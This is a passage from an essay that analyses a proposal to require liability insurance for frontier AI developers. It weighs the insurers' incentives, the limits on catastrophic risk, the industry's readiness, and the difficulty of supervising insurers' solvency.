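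An insurer collects its premium even when every developer complies, but if it stops checking and its clients grow careless, it pays for the accidents that follow. This resembles a vigilant incentive, except that an accident reveals what the insurer missed, so the government doesn't need to monitor every insurer's evaluations. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and, by getting a developer to fix what it finds, lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The insurer saves $5 million in expected claims, so the evaluation is worthwhile even in years without an accident. A developer could choose its own insurer without much harm, because a lenient insurer would have to pay the resulting claims.

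Complacency could still return if developers seemed certain to stay safe without evaluations, because an insurer would then save money by cutting the evaluations. An insurer would also gain little from guarding against a disaster larger than it could pay for. If a danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, society's expected loss is $1 billion, but an insurer with $5 billion in capital has an expected loss of only $5 million. The insurer would not spend $20 million to remove the danger, although the benefit to society would be fifty times the cost.

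Weil acknowledges this limit. For risks too large to insure, he would require insurers to disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He also suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and that courts award punitive damages after near misses. He expects ordinary insurance to help even with extreme risks, because many precautions against insurable risks, such as stronger containment and protection against model theft, also reduce extreme ones.

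Insurers may not be ready for the job. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security. Insuring a few frontier developers may be easier than insuring thousands of businesses that use AI, especially if the law gives insurers a right to inspect. Weil also points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and charged more when they were unsure of the risk.

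He is less convincing when he says that the government would need no AI expertise because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. To check solvency, a supervisor has to estimate how large an insurer's claims could be. An insurer that overlooked a danger would report lower expected claims and appear to need less capital, and only someone who understood the danger could tell that the estimate was too low.
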